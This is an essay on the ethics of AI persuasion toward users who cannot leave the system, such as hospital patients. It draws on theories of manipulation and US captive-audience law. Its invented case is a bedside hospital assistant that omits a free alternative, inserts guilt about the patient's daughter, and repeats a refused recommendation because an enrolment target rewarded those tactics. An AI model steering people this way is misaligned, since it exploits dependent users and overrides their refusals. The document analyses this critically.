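# The ethics of AI persuasion when people cannot switch the system off

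## What it means to have no exit, and what counts as manipulation

The ethics of AI persuasion concerns what an AI system may say, select, repeat or withhold in order to change what people believe, want or do. The subject overlaps with older debates about advertising, propaganda and medical consent, but it takes a particular form when people cannot practically stop using the system. Hospital patients, prisoners, people with dementia and owners of phones with a built-in assistant can all be in this position, though some are much more constrained than others. A *captive user* is someone who cannot leave, switch off or replace an information system without a burden they should not have to bear. Captive users lack *exit*, a practical way to stop using the system and get the same information or service elsewhere.

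Dorothy, an invented patient, is seventy-one and will spend four weeks in a hospital bed after breaking her pelvis in a fall. The fall also broke her phone, so the only screen she can reach is the one over her bed, which runs the hospital's AI assistant. She uses it to order meals, read messages from her daughter, get summaries of the news, look at her test results and ask what they mean. The hospital is the *deploying institution*, which means it provides the system and sets its aims. It would like Dorothy to go on to three weeks in a residential rehabilitation programme, and the assistant recommends this, but she would rather go home.

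Nothing so far is objectionable. The programme may well be the best thing for her, and the hospital would be failing her if it didn't mention it. The difficulty is what the assistant may do next, given that she cannot get away from it.

### Four reasons a person cannot leave

Dorothy's most obvious problem is confinement. Walls, locked doors, court orders and broken bones all keep a person in the room with the screen. Confinement comes in degrees. A prisoner alone in a cell for most of the day is more confined than a patient whom a porter can wheel to the day room, and that patient is more confined than a bus passenger who can get off at the next stop.

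Illness can prevent someone from switching a system off even when nothing else stops them. A person with dementia may be holding the remote control but be unable to form a plan to use it. In law and medicine, *decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The same person can therefore have the capacity to choose lunch but not to decide on a discharge plan. Capacity can also change during the day. Dorothy, who is sharp until she takes her afternoon painkillers, may have capacity for a decision at ten in the morning and lack it at three.

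An off button may also work but carry a penalty for pressing it, such as docked pay, a withdrawn privilege or a later release date. Severe penalties verge on outright threats, while mild ones are harder to see. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) takes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced by the medical case, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. Dorothy similarly suspects that the ward thinks of patients who decline the programme as difficult, and that her discharge date may depend on whether she takes part. She could be wrong and still act on this suspicion, unless somebody she trusts tells her otherwise.

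Switching costs can trap people who face no penalty for leaving and are not ill, because leaving takes more time, money or skill than most people can spare, or cuts them off from others. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that citizens seem to have lost the autonomy they would need to escape the large technology companies "while fully continuing with their life and work". Attachment also makes leaving harder. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes users of companion chatbots who grieve when a software update changes the character they relied on, and he treats this dependence on central commercial platforms as a structural weakness. Dorothy's difficulty is more practical, because her meals and her daughter's messages come through the same screen as the recommendation.

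She therefore faces all four at once, and they call for different remedies. A newspaper and a borrowed phone would ease the confinement but do nothing about the painkillers. A credible promise that refusing has no effect on her discharge would remove the penalty, but she would still be stuck in bed. Someone also has to judge which losses a person should not have to accept, since leaving nearly any information source means giving something up. It seems tolerable to miss the news summary for a day, but not to miss lunch. American courts make a similar judgement when they ask whether unwilling listeners could reasonably have avoided a speaker.

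### What exit normally does

When someone who could leave stays, her staying is weak evidence that she accepts being spoken to, since people also stay out of habit or because they know of nothing better. If she cannot leave, it is hardly evidence at all. The hospital's usage figures may show that Dorothy opens the assistant forty times a day and watched the rehabilitation video to the end. A streaming company could read these figures as satisfaction, but Dorothy was hungry, bored and hoping for a message from her daughter. Using the screen does not mean that she consents to persuasion, and certainly not to rehabilitation, for which the hospital needs a separate and properly informed agreement. Many medical ethicists hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that manipulation undermines the validity of such an agreement, though they agree much less on how to recognise manipulation.

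The possibility of exit also restrains the speaker. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), distinguishes two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse: they can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and press for change, which he called *voice*. When customers leave, revenue falls and managers have a reason to find out what went wrong. That pressure is missing when an assistant irritates Dorothy, because she will still order breakfast through it tomorrow.

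In one respect, voice works better than exit, because a complaint can identify the problem. The journalist Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman's book, gives the example of a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. If he just stopped coming, the owner might never learn whether the hamburger or something else drove him off. Voice can also be used again, while exit ends the conversation. So if Dorothy complains that she does not want to hear about the programme at breakfast, the hospital learns something it could not have learned from a fall in usage.

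Voice lacks force on its own. Lowenstein observes that business partners, and even spouses, listen to each other's requests partly because either could eventually leave, however unlikely that is. The waitress can ignore the complaint about the hamburger, and she has less reason to worry about doing so if the diner must eat there every night. A captive user therefore needs a substitute for the threat of leaving, most likely a person outside the ward's chain of command who receives the complaint and can make the hospital change the system. If Dorothy can complain about the assistant only to the assistant, she has very little voice either. Exit would not solve everything, though. Hirschman questioned whether competition, which relies wholly on exit, works well in certain important situations, and a patient who could choose among three equally pushy assistants would not be much better off.

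Being able to leave also gives a person access to opposing views. At home Dorothy would read the recommendation and then ring her sister, or look up what other patients with the same fracture had done. On the ward she depends on *curation*, the choosing, ordering and summarising of the information that reaches her. Someone who reads a one-sided leaflet in a library can compare it with others on the shelf, but Dorothy has nothing to compare with a one-sided summary above her bed, so she cannot see what it leaves out.

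Finally, exit gives people a rest from persuasion, as when someone walks away from a salesman. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that resisting temptation uses up self-control, so that a worn-down person may form intentions that do not reflect her considered values. Psychologists dispute how real that effect is, but the worry about repetition does not depend on it. The hospital needs Dorothy to accept only once, so she has to refuse every time. If she has a one in twenty chance of giving in each morning, and the mornings are independent, the chance that she gives in at least once in twenty mornings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The independence assumption is crude, since she might harden or start ignoring the screen, but even a small chance of giving in adds up when the listener cannot end the conversation.

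### Persuasion, nudges and coercion

*Persuasion* in the broad sense is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly to mean rational persuasion, in which the speaker offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject. An assistant persuades Dorothy rationally if it tells her how many patients with her fracture walk unaided after the programme and how many do after going home, provided the numbers are sound and she is able to weigh them.

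A *nudge* is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision to improve the choice. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A standard example is putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Another is framing. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate, although the figures are equivalent. Defenders of nudging point out that a surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other, and that something has to sit at eye level. Dorothy's assistant likewise has to list her options in some order.

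The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse what he did. Similarly, either the programme or the home visits must come first on the list, but that does not settle whether the hospital may choose the order for its effect on enrolment.

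*Coercion* is influence by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. It would be coercion if the screen told Dorothy that patients who decline the programme lose their bed tonight. The threat would take away her acceptable options, but she would still understand what was happening to her and could later explain exactly why she agreed.

Most philosophers distinguish *manipulation* from both rational persuasion and coercion. Roughly, it is influence that works by tricking people, staying hidden or bypassing their judgement. Everyday usage is broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with ten tactics that people call manipulative, including exaggerating benefits, inducing guilt, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. It has proved difficult to write a definition that covers all ten without also covering much of ordinary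 social behaviour. Three attempted definitions matter most for a system like Dorothy's.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator affects people's decisions without their being conscious of it and "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". For them, the deeper harm is to autonomy. A coerced person still makes her own decision, though only one option is open to her, while a manipulated person finds out only afterwards, if at all, that someone else influenced her decision.

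The account requires people's ordinary assumptions about the speaker to be correct, but it doesn't require them to know the psychology behind every message. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can guess who put the picture there and roughly why, even if she doesn't know how disgust affects choice. Dorothy probably assumes that the recommendation comes from her doctors and is based on her X-rays. If it comes instead from a contract that pays the hospital for each enrolment, the influence is hidden from her even if every sentence on the screen is true.

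The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies pay for it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

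Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that a person who can see the pressure can weigh it like anything else. Pressure she cannot resist amounts to coercion, and if she gives in to pressure she could have resisted, she has made a choice, perhaps for bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it implies that Janice's father did not manipulate her, which few people will want to say.

Klenk has a further objection that does not rest on intuitions about Janice. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, a trick is no longer manipulation once its target sees through it, so whether the salesman manipulates depends on how alert or lucky his customer is. Being alert also begins to look like the customer's duty, and governments will find it easier to run awareness campaigns than to restrain manipulators. Counting *attempts* at hidden influence could repair the definition, but Klenk notes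 that Susser et al. reject this repair. The worry about awareness campaigns is especially serious for captive users like Dorothy, because teaching her to recognise a persuasive technique does not give her a way to turn it off.

### Manipulation as trickery

Noggle's account, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for those states. A belief falls short of its ideal when it is false, attention when it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice, and an emotion when it does not fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and jealousy out of proportion to the evidence. Concealment helps Iago, but it is not part of Noggle's definition.

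Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's own ideals, so a manipulator tries to make the target think or feel in a way that he himself regards as faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a critical article, credits this choice with keeping the definition out of long-running disputes about autonomy and rationality. But in Barnhill's story, the father thinks extreme guilt is exactly what Janice ought to feel. He believes he is correcting her emotions, so on Noggle's test he does not manipulate her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard for what counts as a fault. That standard classes the father's behavior as manipulation, but applying it requires agreement on how much guilt a trip to New York deserves.

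Nagging is the more familiar counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until the parent gives way has induced no false belief or misplaced emotion, because the parent is simply tired of the subject. In a 2025 book, Noggle extends his theory to cover such cases and calls it the Mistake Account. He argues that this kind of pressure works when the target chooses *akratically*, or against her own better judgement, and that an akratic choice is as much a mistake as a false belief. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing either kind of mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that all manipulative pressure works this way. This doubt seems fair, since a parent who decides that peace in the house is worth buying a phone may be making no mistake.

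### Manipulation as carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method, rather than by the target's state of mind. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if they aim to bring someone to an action, thought or feeling by a particular method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons they may have for that action, thought or feeling. The manipulator need not want to deceive anyone. They choose the method because it will produce the result they want, and would have chosen it even if it had shown the target no reasons at all.

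This suggests a practical question to ask designers. Klenk applies it to the reminders in the meditation app Headspace, asking whether the company chose them because they show users that they have reason to meditate, or would have sent them anyway because they bring people back to the app. In the second case the reminders are manipulative, even if they are sent openly and meditation is good for the user.

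Much of everyday life is manipulative by this standard. Parents distract toddlers, and shopkeepers play pleasant music, without any thought of revealing reasons. Klenk accepts this result but treats manipulation as morally neutral, so such influence is manipulative and often permissible. That is coherent, but it makes the word less informative, because a hospital could manipulate its patients in Klenk's sense without doing anything wrong.

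His definition has a gap on the other side too, because it covers only whether the method reveals reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. Suppose a lawyer wants her client to settle. She carefully explains every sound reason for settling, because she wants him to settle for those reasons, but deliberately withholds the one strong reason against it. Taken literally, the definition does not count this as manipulation, because she was not careless about the reasons for settling, though her client would surely feel manipulated if he found out.

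The account does have an advantage with software. Suppose nobody at Dorothy's hospital decided to use guilt. The managers gave the assistant a target of higher enrolment, and it tried many wordings on many patients and kept the ones that worked, which happened to mention daughters. If manipulation requires an intention to hide something, it is hard to find anyone who had that intention. If it requires the influencer to regard the induced guilt as faulty, there may be no influencer who has any view of the guilt. Carelessness is easier to find, because the managers chose a target and did not ask how the system would reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of several possible answers, along with denying that software can manipulate at all and saying that it does so only in a looser sense. Klenk returns to the problem in his 2025 chapter, where he also warns that persuasion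 for good ends, such as better health, can still use manipulative means. That warning applies to hospitals, since they will have good ends to cite.

### Three messages to the same patient

Three versions of the recommendation show how much the accounts differ. In the first, the assistant describes the programme accurately but doesn't mention that Dorothy could have a physiotherapist visit her at home for free. In the second, it tells her that her daughter will be sick with worry if she goes home. In the third, Dorothy has already said no, clearly and in the morning, and the assistant brings up the programme again at every breakfast, with the same true and relevant reasons.

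| Message | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery (Noggle) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the free home visits | Manipulative if the hospital means her not to notice | Manipulative if the hospital itself thinks the fact matters to her choice | Manipulative if the hospital chose the wording only because it raises enrolment |
| Appeals to guilt about her daughter | Not manipulative while the appeal is open | Manipulative if the hospital thinks the guilt excessive | Manipulative if the hospital chose the appeal only because it works |
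| Repeats good reasons after a refusal | Not manipulative | Not on the 1996 account; on the 2025 account, manipulative if she yields against her own judgement | Manipulative if the hospital repeats itself only because repetition works |

All three accounts can condemn the omission, but each does so on a condition that a hospital acting in good faith might not meet. Its managers may believe that home visits are too unreliable to mention. They would then not be trying to conceal anything, and would not think they had left Dorothy with a faulty picture. They may also have chosen the text because it sets out real reasons for the programme, which puts them in the position of the lawyer above. The definitions depend on what the influencer believed and intended, but whatever the hospital's motives, Dorothy still decides without knowing about an option she would have wanted to consider.

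Whether the guilt appeal is manipulative depends on details that Dorothy cannot see. If her daughter really has told the hospital that she is worried, the message passes on a relevant fact. But if the system has read through Dorothy's messages, found that she is easily swayed by mentions of her daughter, and inserted the sentence for that reason, the targeting is hidden even though the appeal is open. Susser and colleagues would then have grounds to call it manipulation after all.

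The accounts differ most sharply on repetition, where nothing is hidden and every reason is good. The carelessness account is the most useful here, because the ninth statement of an argument seldom reveals anything that the first eight did not, and a designer who schedules it anyway is probably counting on something other than its content. But the assistant might repeat itself innocently, because the afternoon painkillers affect Dorothy's memory and a nurse has noted that she forgets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she does not welcome them. It concludes that this is excessive influence but does not seem to be manipulation.

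### Does lack of exit change the influence or the harm?

Suppose another woman with the same fracture, recovering at home, gets the breakfast message on her tablet. She reads it, closes the app and rings her sister. The words and the sender's aims are the same in both cases. Did the hospital manipulate Dorothy, while the sender merely annoyed the woman at home?

On Klenk's account, lack of exit does not in itself make influence manipulative. Manipulation depends on how the influencer chose the method, and a careless choice is equally careless whether or not the target can leave. Noggle's account supports the same conclusion, though captivity makes the target's mistake more likely and harder to correct. On both accounts, lack of exit is an aggravating circumstance, because the target faces more attempts, has no second opinion and gets no rest between attempts.

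Under the hidden-influence account, by contrast, captivity can help make an omission manipulative. An influence is hidden only if the person could not easily become aware of it, and that depends on where she is. The woman at home can find out about free physiotherapy with one search, but Dorothy has nowhere to search. The same partial text, written with the same intent, can therefore be a poor attempt at concealment in one place and an effective one in the other.

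It can also do so when the institution exploits the captivity or creates it. Philosophers distinguish manipulating a person's mind from manipulating her situation, which the political scientist William Riker described as "structuring the world so you can win". If the hospital had removed the web browser from its bedside screens because patients who read about home care enrolled less often, the removal would itself be an attempt to influence them. If the screens had never had a browser because the hospital bought the cheapest model, Dorothy would be just as stuck, but nobody would have steered her. In an early definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Rudinow similarly treats pressure as manipulative when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. A schedule designed around patients' inability to leave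 the room plausibly fits this definition, if a broken pelvis counts as a weakness of the relevant kind.

For the most part, though, lack of exit seems to make the same influence more harmful without changing what kind of influence it is, so a ban on manipulation might not fully protect people in Dorothy's position. It would cover the concealed contract, the browser removed on purpose and perhaps the sentence about her daughter, but it might well not cover the ninth breakfast message, which is open, accurate and well argued. Any objection to that message has to rest on the fact that she has said no and cannot leave.

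## Streetcar radio and compulsory work meetings: the law of captive audiences

American judges have argued since the early 1950s about whether a listener's inability to leave justifies restricting a speaker. Courts applying the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, generally expect people who dislike a message to look away or walk off. The *captive-audience doctrine* is an exception that allows the government to restrict speech when unwilling listeners cannot reasonably avoid it. Its name comes from the radio advertising trade, where a "captive audience" meant the passengers on a streetcar.

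### Music as you ride

In March 1948 the Capital Transit Company, which ran nearly all the streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., tried playing the radio in one streetcar and one bus. It polled the passengers who heard it, and 92 per cent wanted the programmes to continue. The company then let Washington Transit Radio install loudspeakers, typically six to a vehicle, which played one station for at least eight hours every day except Sunday. By October 1949 they were playing in 212 vehicles, and the company planned to reach 1,500. About 90 per cent of the airtime was music, 5 per cent was announcements such as news and weather, and 5 per cent was advertising.

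Advertisers were paying for an audience that could not turn the sound off. Judge Edgerton (1951) noted in the appeal court, in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia*, that the station had boasted in 1949 of "delivering a guaranteed audience". The radio firm's parent company said in a sales brochure that advertisers paid according to the number of fares, so they needed no surveys to know how many people they reached. The company also described a device that raised the volume by about 25 per cent whenever the announcer read a commercial.

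Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, objected. They had to ride the streetcars for work and found it hard to read or talk over the broadcasts. The city's Public Utilities Commission held hearings, at which other objectors complained about the noise, the quality of the music and the danger of "thought control". But in a survey on board, only 3 per cent of passengers said they would object even if the majority wanted radio. The commission let the service continue.

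Edgerton and two colleagues sided with the riders. He reasoned that most people had to use public transport and Congress had given one company a virtual monopoly of it, so in practice they had to hear whatever that company played. A company that made passengers read its leaflets or get off would obviously be invading their freedom, and Edgerton saw no difference when it made them listen, since they could not shut their ears. He called what they had lost "freedom of attention". Even if most passengers enjoyed the music, he argued, a majority cannot take away a minority's constitutional rights. He also noted that the Supreme Court had recently let a city ban loud sound trucks, even ones carrying political speech, from streets where nobody need hear them for more than a few minutes. He thought it would be paradoxical if a company could still play advertisements to people who had to listen all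 the way home.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his ruling in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). The Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, but the majority was willing to assume that the regulator's approval made the broadcasts government action. It still found no violation. Justice Harold Burton wrote that passengers on a public vehicle do not have the privacy they have at home, and that one objector should not be able to override both the other passengers and the regulator. On whether passengers had a right to hear only the views they wanted to hear, the majority noted that nobody had seriously claimed that the programmes contained "objectionable propaganda". The law professor Caroline Mala Corbin (2009) observes in *The First Amendment Right Against Compelled Listening* that the majority never suggested that riders could avoid the sound. It weighed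 the interests of unwilling listeners against those of the willing listeners, who outnumbered them.

Justice Hugo Black agreed about the music but thought it would violate the First Amendment to subject passengers to "news, public speeches, views, or propaganda of any kind". Taken literally, his view would have barred the news bulletins the company was already playing. Justice Felix Frankfurter took no part in the decision, explaining that he was "a victim of the practice" and felt too strongly about it to judge.

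In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that circumstances can compel people as effectively as orders can. Someone who dislikes a programme can turn it off at home or leave a restaurant that is playing it, but a streetcar passenger has to listen, "or perhaps to sit and to try not to listen". Douglas accepted that the programmes were benign, but he worried that the same loudspeakers could later carry a dominant political or religious group's message to an audience already used to them.

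Dorothy's case is stronger than Pollak's in one respect, because her screen serves only her bed. Washington Transit Radio argued that nobody could give Pollak silence without depriving other passengers of their music, and the majority's reasoning depends on that fact. The hospital could stop recommending the rehabilitation programme to Dorothy and still recommend it to the woman in the next bed, who may want to hear about it. Douglas's worry also applies more strongly to Dorothy. The streetcar company had to broadcast a new programme for everyone to hear, while the hospital can change the assistant's aims without altering anything a visitor would notice.

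The year after the riders lost, Charles Black, a lawyer who had worked on the American Civil Liberties Union's brief for them, published an article on what he called the plight of the captive auditor. Judges had mostly treated the riders' complaint as a matter of privacy or liberty. According to Corbin's summary, Black suggested that freedom from unwanted speech rests on one of the purposes of free speech, the freedom of the mind. If silence is merely a comfort, free speech will nearly always outweigh it. But if people need some control over their attention in order to think, forcing them to listen damages the freedom of mind that free speech is meant to protect.

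### Strong protection at home and little elsewhere

In later cases the Supreme Court has protected listeners mainly in their homes. In *Rowan v. United States Post Office Department* (1970), it upheld a law that let people refuse further mail from a particular sender. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), it allowed the broadcasting regulator to restrict an indecent daytime radio programme, partly because radio enters the home. The majority wrote that telling listeners to switch off was like telling an assault victim "to run away after the first blow". In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Court upheld a town's ban on picketing aimed at a single household.

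Elsewhere, listeners have usually lost. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. The slogan was not legally obscene, and anyone it offended could look away. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), however, a divided Court let a city keep political advertisements out of its buses, and the leading opinion borrowed Douglas's description of passengers as a captive audience. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court ruled eight to one for a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral, and the justices declined to treat the soldier's father as a captive audience there.

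Bhagwat (2025), in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, concludes that the captive-audience doctrine has been "more bark than bite" since 1974. *Lehman* is the only significant precedent he finds for applying it outside the home, and he thinks a city could now keep political advertisements off its buses without mentioning captive audiences.

Corbin, writing earlier, was a little more hopeful about medical settings. In a 1994 case about protests at a family planning clinic, the Supreme Court described the patient inside as "held 'captive' by medical circumstances". In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), it recognised a listener's interest in being free from "importunity, following and dogging" once she has declined an offer to talk. That description comes close to Dorothy's ninth breakfast message. However, both cases concerned protesters outside a clinic, not a hospital speaking to its own patient. The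 Court has also become less sympathetic. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), it unanimously struck down a 35-foot zone around the entrances of abortion clinics. Even the majority accepted that a law aimed at listeners' reactions to speech would count as restricting speech based on its content, which courts rarely allow.

### Could she avoid it, and should she have to?

Corbin derives a two-part test from the cases. An audience is captive if the listener cannot readily avoid the message and should not have to avoid it. The second part is needed because most captive audiences could escape if they gave something up. People could get away from pickets outside their home by leaving it, but courts agree that nobody should have to do that.

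On the factual part, courts generally treat sights as avoidable and sounds as hard to avoid. The Supreme Court has also called the "short, though regular, journey from mail box to trash can" an acceptable burden for people who receive unwanted post. Text on Dorothy's screen is harder to ignore than that standard implies, because she orders her meals on the same screen and can't look away from the recommendation without also looking away from the menu. An assistant can also blend persuasion into something she asked for. When she asks what her latest X-ray means, it can explain the healing of her pelvis in a way that leads towards the programme. Because she can't discard the persuasion unread, as she could a letter, a written message of this kind is harder to avoid than many spoken ones.

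Dorothy does well on the second part too. She is in a medical facility because she has to be, and few people would expect a woman with a broken pelvis to give up breakfast to avoid an argument. She seems to pass the whole test, but the doctrine as courts have developed it allows the government to restrict a private speaker and does not require it to. If no legislature has passed such a restriction, she has nothing to enforce.

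Corbin proposes a further right, against compelled listening, that would stop the government from forcing its own messages on captive listeners. Courts have not yet recognised it. Under the *categorical* version, the right applies whenever the government imposes any message on a captive audience. The *contextual* version lets the government make people listen to information that is factual (accurate and not misleading) and secular, provided that it promotes a goal that incontrovertibly supports their autonomy. Her main test cases are compulsory diversity training and state-mandated counselling of patients.

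If Dorothy is in a county hospital, then under the categorical version both the assistant's first mention of the programme and its reminder not to put weight on her left leg become constitutional matters. That seems too broad, although the hospital could presumably justify the reminder. The contextual version gives more sensible results. A fair comparison of the programme with going home would probably be permissible, because it would help Dorothy decide for herself. A recommendation that leaves out the free physiotherapy visits would not be, because it misleads her. This version improves on the definitions of manipulation, under which the verdict on the omission always depended on what the hospital's managers believed or intended. Under Corbin's standard, a court would decide whether the message is misleading, and it could do so by reading the screen.

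Neither version would apply to a private hospital, since both bind only the government. Bhagwat supports a right against the government too, but he warns that it would have to allow a lot of ordinary compulsion, such as required airline safety announcements and mandatory employee training. He would reserve the strongest protection for public debate, art and literature.

### Speaking to one person or to many

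Bhagwat mainly criticizes Corbin for leaving out private speakers, who have their own right to choose an audience. To settle the conflict between speakers and listeners, he distinguishes *one-to-many* speech, addressed to the public, from *one-to-one* speech, addressed to a particular person. If an offended listener could silence a speech in a public square, everyone who wanted to hear it would lose it, and unpopular ideas would disappear from public debate. But nobody else loses anything when that listener asks one man to stop following her with the same speech. Bhagwat sees communication as a joint activity, so in his view a speaker has no more right to force a personal conversation on someone than to join a club that does not want him.

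The government may therefore punish a speaker who keeps addressing someone after she has clearly told him to stop, though it doesn't have to. She must refuse the speech herself, in words such as "I don't want to hear this". The government may not decide for her which messages she would dislike, because officials could use that power to suppress speech they dislike themselves. Bhagwat applies the idea to *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which a man sent a stream of Facebook messages to a musician who repeatedly blocked him. The Supreme Court treated it as a case about threats, but Bhagwat thinks it should have been enough that he kept messaging her after she blocked him.

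A chatbot talking to one patient is a very clear case of one-to-one speech. Bhagwat's distinction depends on whether stopping the message for one person would take it away from others, and software can stop for Dorothy alone. This would be true even if the hospital replied that it was running a public health campaign that reaches each patient separately.

Bhagwat's argument fits Dorothy less well in other respects. He says that someone who keeps talking to an unwilling individual has often stopped trying to convince her and wants to hurt her. The hospital does want to convince Dorothy, and for her own good. So the case against the hospital has to rest on his claim that nobody has a right to impose a conversation, which is more controversial when the speaker is responsible for the listener's health. Bhagwat also thinks that a refusal should expire, so that people have a chance to change their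 minds. He suggests weeks or months for online contact, but perhaps only an hour or two for conversation in person. A bedside assistant has features of both. A refusal that lasts a month would cover Dorothy's whole stay, but one that lasts two hours would give her almost no protection, because she would have to refuse again at every breakfast.

"Leave me alone" would normally oblige a speaker to stop talking altogether, but Dorothy relies on the assistant for her daughter's messages. She needs to be able to refuse one subject and keep the rest of the service. This is easy enough to build, and it respects Bhagwat's rule against censorship because Dorothy, rather than the government, chooses the subject.

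Captive users may also be unable to refuse in the way the law requires. Someone who is confused in the afternoon may not manage to refuse unambiguously, and someone who depends on the speaker may not dare to. Bhagwat acknowledges that a right people must invoke could be less useful to those with less power, but considers this drawback acceptable. That may be reasonable for adults who receive unwanted text messages, but the drawback is much more serious in a hospital or a care home, where many of the people who most need the right cannot use it without help.

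In *The Captive Audience Doctrine Today*, Wright (2025) finds the law fundamentally unclear about who counts as captive and proposes that courts emphasise "minimal civil respect" by speakers for their audience. This standard would help with a man shouting abuse on a bus, but it is harder to apply to chatbots, which are very good at being polite. The ninth breakfast message would easily pass if respect were a matter of tone, but fail if respect included taking no for an answer. In that case, the result would depend mostly on Dorothy's refusal, and Bhagwat is more specific about refusal than Wright.

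### Meetings that workers could not skip

American employers have long held compulsory meetings to talk workers out of joining a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects private-sector workers' right to organise, ruled in *Babcock & Wilcox* (1948) that employers could discipline or dismiss anyone who stayed away, and the rule lasted 76 years.

The case that ended it came from two Amazon warehouses on Staten Island, New York. In April 2021 employees founded the Amazon Labor Union, which campaigned from a tent at a bus stop across the street. Between November 2021 and April 2022 Amazon held meetings urging workers to reject the union, and it agreed for the purposes of the case that attendance had been compulsory. The company also controlled what appeared on a digital message board for staff. In July 2021 managers took down a post by an employee, Dana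 Miller, inviting colleagues to the tent to sign a petition for a paid holiday. In March 2022 they left up a post offering "VOTE NO" T-shirts in the break room.

McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ruled in *Amazon.com Services LLC*, the board's decision of 13 November 2024, that removing Miller's post was unlawful discrimination. By three votes to one, the board also overruled *Babcock & Wilcox*, whose holding the majority called "largely unexplained". The NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* summarises the board's three reasons for banning compulsory meetings. Workers have a right to decide whether, when and how to take part in a debate about a union. Compulsory meetings let the employer watch them while it talks about that right. And an employer that can dismiss workers for staying away is also showing its economic power over them, which makes its message coercive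 even if the speaker is pleasant.

Employers could still hold voluntary meetings and argue against unions. The board said such a meeting is lawful if workers know its subject in advance and know that attendance is voluntary, that they will not be penalised for staying away, and that the employer will keep no record of who came. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, emphasises that the ruling bans compulsion, not anti-union speech.

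The Amazon workers were less captive than Dorothy in that they went home at night and could cross the street to the tent to hear the other side. A patient who hears only from the assistant over her bed has no similar way to hear another view. The union won the vote at one warehouse and lost at the other, so compulsory meetings do not decide every election.

California tried to extend the principle beyond unions with Senate Bill 399 (SB 399), which took effect in January 2025. It barred employers from punishing or threatening workers who declined to attend a meeting, or to "receive, or listen to any communications", meant to convey the employer's opinion about religion or politics. Political matters included elections, legislation, regulation and the decision to join a union. Workers who stayed away from such a meeting during working hours would still be paid, and employers who broke the law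 faced lawsuits and a penalty of $500 per employee for each violation. The wording is broad enough to cover an app or a chatbot. If a workplace assistant began every shift with management's view of a ballot measure, the company would probably have broken the law by disciplining workers who skipped the message.

Three business groups sued before the law took effect. In September 2025, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Judge Daniel Calabretta of the Eastern District of California stopped the state from enforcing it while the case continued. According to OnLabor, he found that the section on unions probably conflicted with federal labour law and that the rest probably violated the First Amendment. He rejected the state's argument that workers were a captive audience. *Captive Audience Ban Meets Starkly Different Fate In Calif., Ill* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a federal judge in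 Illinois threw out a challenge to that state's ban the same day.

The appeal court upheld the California order on 29 October 2026. Judge Tallman (2026), in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, wrote that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had ever used the captive-audience idea to justify restricting private speech in a private place because of its content. Courts had accepted it only where the government was managing its own property, as with the buses in *Lehman*, or where a rule about the time, place or manner of speech applied regardless of what was said. He did not rule on the conflict with federal labour law. The order is still preliminary, so the case could continue, but the state's position is now weak.

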